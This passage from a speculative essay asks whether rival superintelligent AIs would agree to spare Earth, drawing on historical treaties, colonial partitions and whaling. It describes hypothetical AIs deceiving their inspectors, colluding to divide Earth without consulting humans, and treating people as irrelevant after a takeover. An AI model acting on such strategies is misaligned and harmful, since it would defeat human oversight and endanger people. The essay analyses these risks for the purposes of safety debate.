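AIs might be better than states at making such agreements. Filan notes in the AXRP interview that developers can log an AI's training data and examine its artificial neurons far more easily than anyone can examine a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that rival AIs might inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent them. There might also be only a few parties, as there were in Antarctica in 1959. Cheating on a limit on shade would be hard to hide because a large swarm dims the Sun and glows in infrared, whereas Soviet whalers could hide their catches by falsifying reports.

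Inspecting motives is harder. An AI that opened its code to a rival would reveal its weaknesses, and the rival could not easily tell whether the code it saw was the code in use. A more capable AI might be able to deceive its inspectors.

Enforcement also becomes harder when power shifts quickly. In the Antarctic example, the certainty of losing 50 was enough to deter a government that would gain 10 by breaking the agreement. If an AI doubles its strength relative to the others three times, the loss they can impose may fall to 25, then 12.5, then about 6. That is less than the gain of 10, so the agreement no longer deters the AI, even though everyone can see the breach. States have faced such shifts, but usually over decades. An agreement among AIs would probably have to limit how fast each could grow, which is a much larger concession than leaving Earth alone.

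The risk of war might deter AIs less than it deterred Britain and France when they spared central Siam, because an AI with copies in many places could lose most of its factories and recover. But an AI could also expect to live long enough to suffer the lasting effects of a war that ruined the solar system, which would give it a reason to avoid one.

Even excellent bargaining between rival AIs would not help people unless one of the AIs wanted Earth protected. Britain and France settled their claims to the Sahara peacefully without consulting the Tuareg. Rival AIs could make an equally stable agreement to divide Earth.

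A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to spare humans. Killing its creators would make an AI look treacherous, and other AIs, including any it met from other stars, would be more careful about dealing with it. Another commenter answered that a superintelligence would see humans as a type of rock, and nobody can break a promise to a rock. The second commenter may be right when rivals share a view of the victims, since Europe kept trading with the United States after the removal of the Cherokees. The first argument is stronger if an AI can't be sure how the others see humans, because sparing humans would then be a precaution that uses few resources.

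### Sympathy without voters

Parks and whales had defenders who could vote, campaign and embarrass officials, but misaligned AIs would not have to answer to such a public. A commenter on *On eating the sun* argues that the real drawback of sparing Earth is the delay from not turning it at once into an efficient industrial machine, and that a majority of people would never vote for that conversion. Their opposition is reassuring only while people's votes decide what happens.

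People may matter less even if the AIs work for human governments. Binder argues that governments have had to consider their citizens because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with oil wealth can often ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every state in that position.

The lack of a public could also remove some dangers. Western voters wanted the Black Hills opened to miners, and Congress extended homesteading to please voters. An AI would have no landless settlers to satisfy. Human writing might also have given it some sympathy for people, as Christiano hopes, and it could act on that sympathy without first persuading an indifferent legislature.

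But one sympathetic AI might not be enough to protect Earth. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that if only some of the AIs wanted rapid industrial expansion, it would still happen unless all the AIs reached an agreement or the others fought to stop it. Congress could protect the Grand Canyon because nobody else had the power to build a dam there. An AI that wanted to protect Earth would need similar power over its rivals while industry was still on Earth and restraint meant giving up a lot.

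### Where argument from history stops

In every historical case, the rivals needed food, breathable air and a tolerable climate. Whalers could exterminate whales and settlers could drive people off their land, but neither had any use for a lifeless planet. Human competitors have damaged the climate even though they all depend on it, and superintelligences might not depend on it at all. These cases therefore can't show how far rivals would go if they didn't need a living planet.

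History also can't show how quickly rival superintelligences could leave Earth. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult a Dyson swarm would be to build. They warn that arguments from analogy easily turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. For example, one side could cite how quickly factory ships opened the Southern Ocean to whaling, and the other could reply that Antarctica remains unmined more than a century after the first territorial claim.

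Their alternative is to work out a detailed engineering route to a technology, then estimate how much faster AIs of a given ability could follow it. Binder's work on solar power is the only public example they could think of, and it deals with industry on Earth. For Earth's safety, the more important unknown is how long rivals would depend on the planet before they could expand without it.
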